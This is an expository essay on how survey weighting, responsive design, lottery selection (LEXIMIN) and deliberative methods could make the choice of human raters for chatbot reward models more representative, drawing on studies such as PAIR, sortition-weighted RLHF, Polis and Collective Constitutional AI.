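Survey researchers have recently begun bringing their methods to AI. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) observe that few AI researchers have training in data collection. In May 2026, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter taught a course called *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* at a survey research conference. Weights for estimating a population average are well understood, but Eckman's keynote listed their use in model training as another open question.

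Farquhar and colleagues found that the benefit of weighting depends on the model. Weights improved a straight-line model, which has to compromise between all its data points. Neural networks that classified images performed about the same or slightly worse with weights, even though the weights removed the bias from the error estimates. A flexible model such as a neural network fits its training examples too closely, so its training error looks too low. Active learning chooses hard examples, which makes the error look too high. The two biases partly cancel, and weighting removes only the second.

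Reward models are large neural networks, so the warning applies to them. But the tests measured average performance on images that each had a single right answer, though some of the labels were noisy. They don't show how weights would affect a minority whose answers conflict with everyone else's. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a guideline for research on population health, instead advises using survey weights throughout, because weighting only the evaluation can't fully correct a model trained without them.

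The most direct test on annotators is a simulation by Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Half of their simulated population was more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. They trained classifiers on 3,000 tweets, first with six annotators of each kind per tweet and then with half of the more sensitive annotators removed. To correct the imbalance, they duplicated the remaining sensitive annotators' answers, which has the same effect as doubling the weight of those answers.

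With the copies, the predicted probability that people would find a tweet offensive was about as accurate as with balanced data. The yes-or-no classifications hardly changed. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying didn't help overall, but it seemed to help on tweets that divided the annotators, which are the cases that matter most for Noor. However, the simulation removed annotators at random, whereas selecting by information gain would remove the ones who disagreed most.

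A developer can train one reward model with weights and one without, then compare them on each group's answers. A quota avoids much of the problem by collecting answers in the right proportions from the start.

### Changing the plan during collection

Groups may respond at different rates, so a project that begins with the right quotas can still end up with the wrong mix of people. *Responsive design for household surveys* (Groves and Heeringa, 2006) describes how to adjust a survey while it is running. Researchers decide in advance which features of the survey they might change, monitor costs and likely errors, change those features according to set rules, and combine the data from all phases.

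Their example from Chicago shows how to pursue people who don't respond. In the first phase, researchers paid $60 for an interview. In the second, they offered $100 to everyone whom interviewers thought likely to agree and to a random half of those they thought unlikely. About 39 percent of the unlikely group took part. In this kind of design, each answer from the sampled half counts twice, to represent the half that researchers did not pursue. A feedback project could likewise offer more pay to a random half of the raters who ignored its first invitation.

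Researchers who run household surveys also favor efficient choices, within limits. For the last phase of a US survey on families and fertility, the researchers were up to four times as likely to select neighborhoods where they expected the most interviews. They estimated that the resulting weights would raise the variance by about 20 percent. A developer using information gain would do something similar, except that the researchers set the selection probabilities and estimated their effect on variance beforehand.

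Groves and Heeringa recommend moving to a new phase when further effort of the same kind stops changing the results. In a feedback project, the estimated split on family questions could also stop changing because the software has stopped asking people like Noor. The developer should therefore check whether the randomly drawn answers are stable.

A higher response rate doesn't always make a sample more representative. Schouten and colleagues give the example of a Dutch survey whose response rate rose from 47 to 60 percent in its second month. The share of respondents with a foreign-born parent fell from 12.9 to 12.5 percent, although the share among everyone invited was 15 percent.

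Survey researchers have proposed an indicator of how evenly people respond, R = 1 − 2S, where S is the standard deviation of people's chances of responding. R equals 1 when everyone has the same chance. Suppose a developer has 2,000 potential raters and asks 1,000 of them one question each, including 50 of the 400 minority members and 950 of the 1,600 others. Minority members then have a 12.5 percent chance of being asked and the others have a 59 percent chance, so S is 0.19 and R is 0.63.

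R can be misleading when the project asks only a small part of the pool. If the same 1,000 answers came from a pool of 20,000, R would be 0.96, although the minority would be just as underrepresented. The researchers also give a formula for the largest possible bias, which for a yes-or-no question is (1 − R) divided by four times the average chance. This maximum is 19 percentage points for both pools, so it is safer to monitor than R. *Estimation of response propensities and indicators of representative response using population-level information* (Bianchi, Shlomo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate such indicators from population totals when researchers know nothing about the people who didn't respond.

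A developer that already knows how different groups respond can set the whole plan in advance. *Optimizing quality of response through adaptive survey designs* (Schouten, Calinescu and Luiten, 2013) treats this as an optimization problem in which researchers either maximize the quality of the sample within a budget or minimize the cost of reaching a required quality. A developer collecting feedback could maximize information gain within a budget while requiring a minimum number of answers from every stratum.

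### Auditing the selection

An audit needs a reference sample that the selection rule has not influenced. The developer draws raters at random within each stratum, gives them randomly chosen comparisons, and keeps their answers out of both training and selection. If the comparisons were instead chosen for information gain, more of them would be difficult, and the reward model's error rate would look higher than it is.

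With 200 reference answers on disputed questions, the standard error of a 26 percent share is about 3 points, so the developer could easily detect that the software's chosen raters favored the minority's view only 14 percent of the time. Measuring errors within the minority takes more data. For a standard error of 5 points on a 50 percent share, the developer needs 100 minority answers, which means collecting 500 random answers or deliberately oversampling the minority.

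The auditor then compares the number of questions, the share of close comparisons and the reward model's errors across strata. They should repeat this analysis with raters grouped by how often they disagreed with others in the random first stage. This can reveal that the software neglects people like Noor and Ilse, even if such people are spread evenly across demographic groups. Repeated questions can then distinguish them from raters like Tom. The auditor should measure disagreement and errors on different answers, because otherwise one careless answer would count as both a disagreement and an error.

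The table lists signs that selection is narrowing, with figures from the examples above where possible.

| Sign | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few people supply most of the answers | Divide 1 by the sum of each rater's squared share of the answers | With 100 raters, this falls from 100 to 18 if ten of them supply three-quarters |
| The chosen raters' answers move away from the reference sample | Compare the two on the same questions | Support for B is 14 percent instead of 26 |
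| A group's estimated consistency falls, but its members still repeat their answers | Compare β with the repeat rate | Minority β is 0.66 and majority β is 2.20, but both groups repeat 82 percent of answers |
| The weights become more unequal | Track the effective sample size in each batch | It falls from 900 to 377 as the random share drops from 50 to 10 percent |
| A group gets only lopsided comparisons | Count questions by estimated reward gap | Minority raters compare good answers with bad ones, but rarely two good ones |

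Others can check the result only if the developer reports how it chose people. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assesses whether papers state how many annotators they used, where they recruited them and what training and language skills they had. A project that selects raters by information gain should also publish its target population, random share, response rates and weights, along with the effective sample size for each group.

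### Missed viewpoints, privacy and averages

Demographic strata can miss viewpoints. If people who share Noor's view are spread evenly across demographic groups, the software can meet every quota without asking any of them. Random draws within strata protect them, as do strata based on opinions. Random draws do less for Ilse. With 250 draws from a pool of 1,000, she has about a 22 percent chance of answering at least one randomly assigned question. That gives her a fair chance of taking part, but it isn't enough for the model to learn her preferences.

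Collecting demographic data also creates privacy risks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) studied 20 people in Malaysia, and some of its demographic categories contained only one participant. The study kept identifying details separate from the answers and reported anonymized results. A developer could have an outside organization hold the demographic data and supply only stratum codes. But published weights can still reveal group membership, since anyone with a weight of 4 in the example must belong to the minority. Merging small strata reduces this risk but makes those groups harder to audit. Strata based on religion or medical opinions need particular care because membership in them is itself sensitive information.

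A third objection is that weighting achieves nothing if the chatbot serves only the average user. After weighting, 26 percent of answers to a disputed question support the minority's view, but a chatbot that follows the majority will still give the other answer. Similarly, the simulation by Eckman and colleagues produced better probabilities but almost the same classifications.

Weights can still change the outcome when the minority feels strongly. In the earlier example where the minority scored "decide alone" at −3, that reply averaged 1.8 and lost to "mention families", which scored 2. Without weights, the minority would count for only 5 percent, its share of the answers collected, and "decide alone" would average 2.7 and win. Weights can make this difference only if the reward model keeps separate scores for the two groups.

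## Choosing raters by lottery and letting them deliberate

Sampling rules from survey research keep Noor's chance of being asked above zero, but the size of that chance still depends on the software's scores. Organizers of citizens' assemblies choose members by lottery, usually subject to quotas, rather than by scoring their usefulness. This method is called sortition. The members then hear from experts and discuss the question before they decide. A developer who wants raters to hold authority could adopt the lottery, the discussion or both.

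### How a lottery with quotas works

Organizers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people and draw the panel from the 2 to 5 percent who typically volunteer. Volunteers rarely resemble the public. College graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than other people (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*). Organizers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

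Older selection software filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of ending up on it. LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed, works out those chances before the draw:

1. It finds a few panels that meet all the quotas.
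2. It calculates the fairest lottery over those panels, which is the one that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible. If several lotteries tie, it compares their second-smallest chances, then their third-smallest, and so on.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer. If there is one, it adds that panel and returns to step 2.
4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random from the finished lottery.

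Suppose 90 volunteers are of type A and 10 are of type B, and the quotas require five of each on a panel of ten. The 90 type A volunteers' chances of being selected must add up to five, so the smallest can't exceed 5/90, or 5.6 percent. LEXIMIN reaches that limit by giving all 90 the same chance, and gives each type B volunteer a 5/10, or 50 percent, chance. A lottery that always seated the same five type A volunteers would also meet the quotas, but it would leave the other 85 with no chance.

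### Equal chances and the choice of quotas

A type B volunteer in the example is nine times as likely as a type A volunteer to serve. Whether that is unequal treatment depends on whether one compares volunteers or everyone invited. If the organizers invited 1,000 people of each type, 9 percent of type A and 1 percent of type B volunteered. The quotas offset this difference, so before anyone replied, the average invited person of either type had a 0.5 percent chance of serving (9 percent of 5.6 percent for type A, 1 percent of 50 percent for type B).

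That justification holds only because each type makes up half the public. If type B were a tenth of the public and both types volunteered at the same rate, the same quotas would make a type B person nine times as likely to be chosen as anyone else.

Whoever sets the quotas has much of the power that a lottery is meant to remove. The ten real panels that Flanigan and colleagues studied used between four and eight kinds of quota, based on characteristics such as gender, age and education. Suppose Noor and nine others in a pool of 100 want families involved in medical decisions. If ten people are drawn at random with no quota for that view, about a third of the possible panels include nobody who holds it. A quota could guarantee a place for one person who does. A developer could make the choice of quotas easier to trust by having an outside body set them and by publishing them before recruitment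 starts.

LEXIMIN meets the quotas while giving volunteers much more equal chances of selection than the older software did. In the case with the most volunteers, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The older software gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6 percent. In nine of the ten cases, the older software left some volunteers with almost no chance.

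The volunteers the algorithm neglected tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. If graduates make up 60 percent of a pool but may fill only 30 percent of the places, they are overrepresented by a factor of two. If people over 60 are also overrepresented by a factor of two, a graduate over 60 has a combined factor of four. Flanigan and colleagues found that volunteers with the highest factors consistently had some of the lowest chances of being selected. A developer who writes simple code to fill quotas could exclude such people without noticing.

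LEXIMIN does not use a consistency score. If Noor, Tom and Ilse have the same quota characteristics, they have the same chance of being selected, regardless of how much the model would learn from their answers. But LEXIMIN can select only from volunteers, and Ilse, who dislikes taking advice from machines, may not volunteer to rate them.

Organizers can also let people check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, they turned LEXIMIN's lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. Each volunteer could look up how many panels included them. One volunteer was on 47 panels and so had a 4.7 percent chance of being selected, which is a simpler explanation than raters usually get when they want to know why software passed them over.

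### Training on a panel's preferences

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (February 2026), Sana, Wu and Wells applied LEXIMIN to feedback that PRISM had collected from 1,394 raters. They set quotas to match US adults on seven characteristics, including religion and marital status. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

They tested two training schemes. The first trained a chatbot only on the panel's comparisons. The second used everyone's comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn in a representative lottery, which is higher for people who are scarce in the pool. In the example above, a type B rater would count nine times as much as a type A rater. Horvitz–Thompson weighting, by contrast, divides by a person's chance of having been asked. Both of the tested schemes gave a rater the same total influence whether they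 had made ten comparisons or a hundred.

The researchers compared the panel and weighted versions with a chatbot trained on the full pool without weights and one trained on PRISM's own US subset, which PRISM's creators had selected to be representative. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of 75 principles from a public exercise in the United States, then ranked the chatbots' answers against the principles. With the largest chatbot, the panel version beat the full-pool version 62 percent of the time and the US-subset version 58 percent of the time. The weighted version beat the full-pool version 52 percent of the time.

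Sana, Wu and Wells also prove that the weighted scheme has the same training objective as the panel scheme averaged over every possible draw. Representativeness alone therefore can't explain why the panel version ranked well above the weighted one. One explanation is luck, because they drew only one panel and a different 145 people might have given different results. Another is repetition, since every chatbot got the same amount of training and those with less data saw each comparison more often.

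| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

The two chatbots with the least data ranked first and second. The researchers retrained both for fewer steps and got the same order, but the panel version still used each comparison more than 12 times. Comparing the weighted and unweighted pools avoids this problem, but the advantage there was small. Even that result combines two changes, because the unweighted version also let prolific raters count for more.

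The panel was less American than its quotas suggest, with only 56 of its 145 members based in the United States and another 27 in the United Kingdom. The results also depend on one judge model. Because all the feedback already existed, the experiment did not test a lottery alongside software that chooses whom to ask next.

### Drawing the panel first, then choosing the questions

A developer could use a lottery to choose raters and information gain to choose the questions to ask them. No published project appears to have tried this.

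The developer would first draw a panel with LEXIMIN. The software would then pick the comparisons that would give the model the most information and distribute them among the members, with a minimum and a maximum number for each person. Suppose a panel of 100 gives 5,000 answers, and each member answers between 30 and 80 questions. In the most unequal case, 40 members answer 80 questions each and the other 60 answer 30 each. If the developer then gives every member the same total weight, the effective sample size is 4,000, which means a fifth less precision than if all members had answered the same number of questions.

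The minimum set of questions for each rater should include some close comparisons and some questions from each subject on which people are likely to disagree. Otherwise, Tom might get only lopsided comparisons, and Noor might get no questions about families. The set should also include some randomly chosen questions, so that the developer can audit the selection.

The software could still favor some members when it distributes the rest of the questions. To prevent this, the developer can have it treat all members as equally consistent at that stage. In Liu and colleagues' formula, raters differ only in their consistency, β, so if every member had the same β, the software would choose only the question, and the member would be picked at random.

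Choosing raters by lottery may sacrifice little information. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with 20 raters, choosing only the questions achieved 89 percent of the error reduction from choosing both questions and raters. But the simulation assumed that all raters had the same preferences, so the figure could differ for a panel that disagrees.

The nearest published test is the opinion-survey system of Ding and colleagues, which chooses questions by information gain and people by clustering. Choosing questions this way predicted people's answers better than choosing them at random, and the lead grew as the system asked more questions. Planning several questions ahead hardly helped. After four rounds with a tenth of the people answering, it predicted 48.5 percent of answers correctly, compared with 48.8 percent for planning one question at a time. Ding and colleagues also prove that, under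 certain assumptions, choosing the question first and then the people comes within a constant factor of the best possible plan. The proof requires choosing informative people, so it would not cover a lottery.

Even a perfectly drawn panel can answer only the questions it receives. If the software's comparisons never mention families, Noor's place on the panel doesn't help her. Members should therefore be able to propose their own comparisons, and the developer should put some of these to the whole panel.

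### What discussion adds for each kind of rater

Members of a citizens' assembly discuss questions with each other as well as answering them. In a Deliberative Poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample first answers a survey. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey again.

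Discussion could help Tom form a settled opinion by making him weigh his mother's illness against his own independence instead of thinking of one at a time. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) found indirect support for this in data from Deliberative Polls. After deliberation, more people ranked policies as if they had placed them along a single scale and preferred those closest to their own position. Such rankings make it less likely that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The change was larger on issues that people had thought less about. People did not generally agree more after deliberating.

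No published study appears to have tested whether discussion makes people more consistent when they choose between the same chatbot answers more than once. A developer could test this by asking panel members the same questions twice before a discussion and twice after it, then comparing how often their choices match in each round. Discussion may not help a member who clicks at random out of boredom, but the test would show that too.

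Noor's views are already settled, but discussion lets her explain them, which a comparison doesn't. When she picks B, the dataset records one vote against nine. If she tells the group that her father understood his diagnosis only because her brother explained it, the others can decide whether that matters to them. Ilse can argue that people stop thinking for themselves when a machine recommends too much. Others may accept that as a reason for caution about some subjects, even if they don't share her general dislike of advice.

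Discussion can also produce an answer that nobody offered the raters. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a Deliberative Poll about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. A choice between "allow" and "forbid" would not have captured that condition. Noor and the majority might similarly agree on an answer C, in which the chatbot first asks patients whether they want their family involved.

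### Seats for outlooks and separate meetings for small groups

An outlook held by one person in a thousand has little chance of a place on a panel of 100 chosen by lottery. In *Discursive Representation* (2008), the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose choosing members to represent discourses instead, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, including assumptions about what matters and who should decide. To find the discourses, researchers can ask people to rank a set of statements from most to least agreeable, then look for patterns that recur across the rankings. They then invite people whose rankings closely match each pattern, so a discourse gets a seat however few people hold it.

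This method may suit Ilse better than any demographic quota. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that one person can draw on several discourses. Nobody shares all of Ilse's preferences, but many people may share some of her distrust of machine advice, and she could speak for it more clearly than they would.

Seats chosen this way are for discussion and shouldn't carry equal votes. If five outlooks get two seats each, an outlook held by 1 percent of the public gets 20 percent of the votes. A developer could instead invite the people in these seats to address a panel chosen by lottery and let only the panel vote. This follows Mansbridge's distinction between deliberating and voting. The researchers who choose the statements and interpret the patterns also have a lot of influence over which outlooks count, much as people who set quotas do.

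Even with a seat, Noor may find it hard to defend an unpopular view alone. Some theorists suggest that disadvantaged groups first meet on their own, in "enclaves". Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) argue for including such meetings in public forums. A common worry is that like-minded people push one another toward extremes. In their case study of a forum for disempowered people, participants considered a range of views, learned about the subject and persuaded outsiders to take their conclusions seriously. One case can't show how often this happens. For a panel on medical advice, the members who share Noor's view could meet for an hour before the full discussion to work out their best arguments. Ilse has nobody to meet with, so she would depend more on a moderator who makes sure everyone speaks.

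### How Polis chooses statements

Polis, an open-source website used by governments and companies, collects opinions from large groups without face-to-face discussion. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They can't reply to one another, so they can see that others disagree but can't ask why.

With hundreds of statements, nobody votes on them all, so Polis has to choose which one each person sees next. It picks at random but favors statements that more people agree with, that fewer people pass on, and whose votes help separate participants with different opinions. New statements get a temporary boost so that they can collect some votes.

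This is close to choosing questions by how much they would reveal, and it doesn't exclude any participant, but it can still affect how often minority views are shown. A statement by Noor would get little support but would help to separate people, so Polis might keep showing it. A statement by Ilse that only she agrees with would soon lose its boost, and it would neither get much support nor help to separate people.

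Polis also groups people who vote alike, and it can score a statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose it has put people who share Noor's view in their own group.

| Statement | Agreement in the majority group | Agreement in Noor's group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients should decide alone | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Families should take part | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Ask patients whether they want their family involved | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

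The score protects Noor's group from principles it opposes, but it doesn't help the group get its own principle adopted. That protection also depends on Polis identifying the group. If people who share her view agree with everyone else on most other subjects, Polis may group them with the majority.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to have members of the public write one. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the two organizations recruited about 1,000 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and to add their own. Sana, Wu and Wells later used the resulting 75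 principles to compare their chatbots.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per statement. If a tenth of the participants shared Noor's view, an average statement would have received three or four votes from them, which is too few to tell what they think of it. The project kept statements with broad support across opinion groups and left out those that divided the groups, including one that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The final list therefore contains little about the questions on which participants disagreed most.

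The public's constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written for Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on the public version. That model showed less social bias than a comparison model in tests on nine characteristics, and it performed equally well in language and math. These results suggest that public principles need not make a chatbot less capable, but they don't show whether people with minority views were better served.

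### Public-input exercises in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries review chatbot answers on sensitive subjects. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. The study compared these rankings with those of a model that applied the company's written rules, the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political, sexual and graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

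Participants did not discuss the prompts or see the changes that OpenAI drew from their answers. OpenAI decided which changes to adopt through an internal review. It acknowledges that more deliberation is needed before it makes larger changes.

The company later released the criteria that participants had used. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain that for each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Participants did not see the criteria that others added. If Noor had written that an answer should mention the family, nobody else could have agreed or objected.

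The released data come in two versions. In the full version, a criterion's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that Noor wrote and only she rated, at 10, would count as much as one that 16 people gave an average rating of 5, so one person's rating can carry considerable weight. The shorter version keeps only about four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects dominant perspectives. Yet the two versions matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers on 75 and 76 percent of pairs. A developer who checked only those figures would not notice that minority criteria had disappeared.

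Some companies have supported deliberation. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes a forum where more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat people. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a November 2025 forum on AI agents, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has planned a larger one for 2026.

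Anthropic has recently gathered views mostly through surveys and interviews. It interviewed 81,000 Claude users and surveyed the American public, and it reports that Americans who disagreed about AI differed mainly in how strongly they felt. It has also held conversations with philosophers, clergy and others, which it hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution. Experts invited for their knowledge can raise considerations that the public would miss, but they cannot claim to represent the public.

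None of these exercises appears to have bound a company to follow the results, and Coyne argues that raters cannot hold authority unless the company is bound. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects that Claude's constitution leaves the final decision with Anthropic and could close off public debate by seeming to settle open questions. A developer could partly meet this objection by stating in advance which decisions the panel will make and publishing a reason whenever it overrules the panel.

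### Dominant speakers, changed minds and cost

Evidence from Deliberative Polls is fairly reassuring for critics who worry that confident people dominate deliberation. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 polls and found no regular or strong tendency for groups to move toward the views of their more privileged members. These groups had trained moderators and balanced materials, so the result may not carry over to an unmoderated chat among raters. The result also concerns changes in average opinion and doesn't show whether everyone got to speak.

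How a group decides can affect who speaks. In experiments, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found that women spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously, or when a group with many women decided by majority. The same may hold for people with a minority opinion, though the experiments were about gender. If so, a small group in which only Noor wants families involved should try to reach a unanimous decision. The developer can also collect everyone's answers privately before and after the discussion, so nobody has to vote in front of the others.

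High agreement at the end isn't necessarily a good sign. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies to decide how organizations may use people's data, notes that such panels typically reach high agreement. Noor may have persuaded the others, been persuaded by them, or just stopped arguing. The private answers can help distinguish these cases, especially if members answer again a few weeks later.

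A second objection is that people who have deliberated no longer resemble the public. In a 2019 experiment, more than 500 US voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn (2021) compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without taking part. The deliberators' policy views shifted considerably, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together.

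How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. If the developer wants to know what the public prefers now, it should use the answers from before the discussion. If support for B rises from 10 to 30 percent after the panel hears Noor's reasons, the developer should not report that 30 percent of patients prefer B. If the panel has authority to decide, the developer should use the later figure, for the same reason that courts ask jurors for a verdict after they hear the evidence. Users who missed the discussion may still dislike the result, so the developer should publish both figures along with the panel's reasons.

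The time deliberation takes is a harder problem. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total and considered just over 50 proposals, or roughly 20 hours per proposal. In 1,000 hours, raters who spent two minutes on each comparison could judge 30,000. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that ran forums for Meta, reports that such forums are feasible and produce usable recommendations, though it has an interest in saying so.

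A developer can't have a panel discuss every comparison, so it has to save discussion for a few questions. Good candidates are questions on which people disagree with one another but each person gives the same answer when asked again, because more data won't resolve that kind of disagreement. The panel could discuss ten such questions and agree on a principle for each, and its members could then judge ordinary comparisons on their own. Organizers can also involve people who aren't on the panel, as in a 2024 assembly on disinformation in Germany, where members worked with online contributions from thousands of people.

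Someone still has to apply the panel's principles to thousands of individual answers. OpenAI used a model for a similar task and found that the interpretation depended on which model it chose. The panel could check the work by judging a random sample of those answers itself, including some on which Noor and the majority had disagreed.
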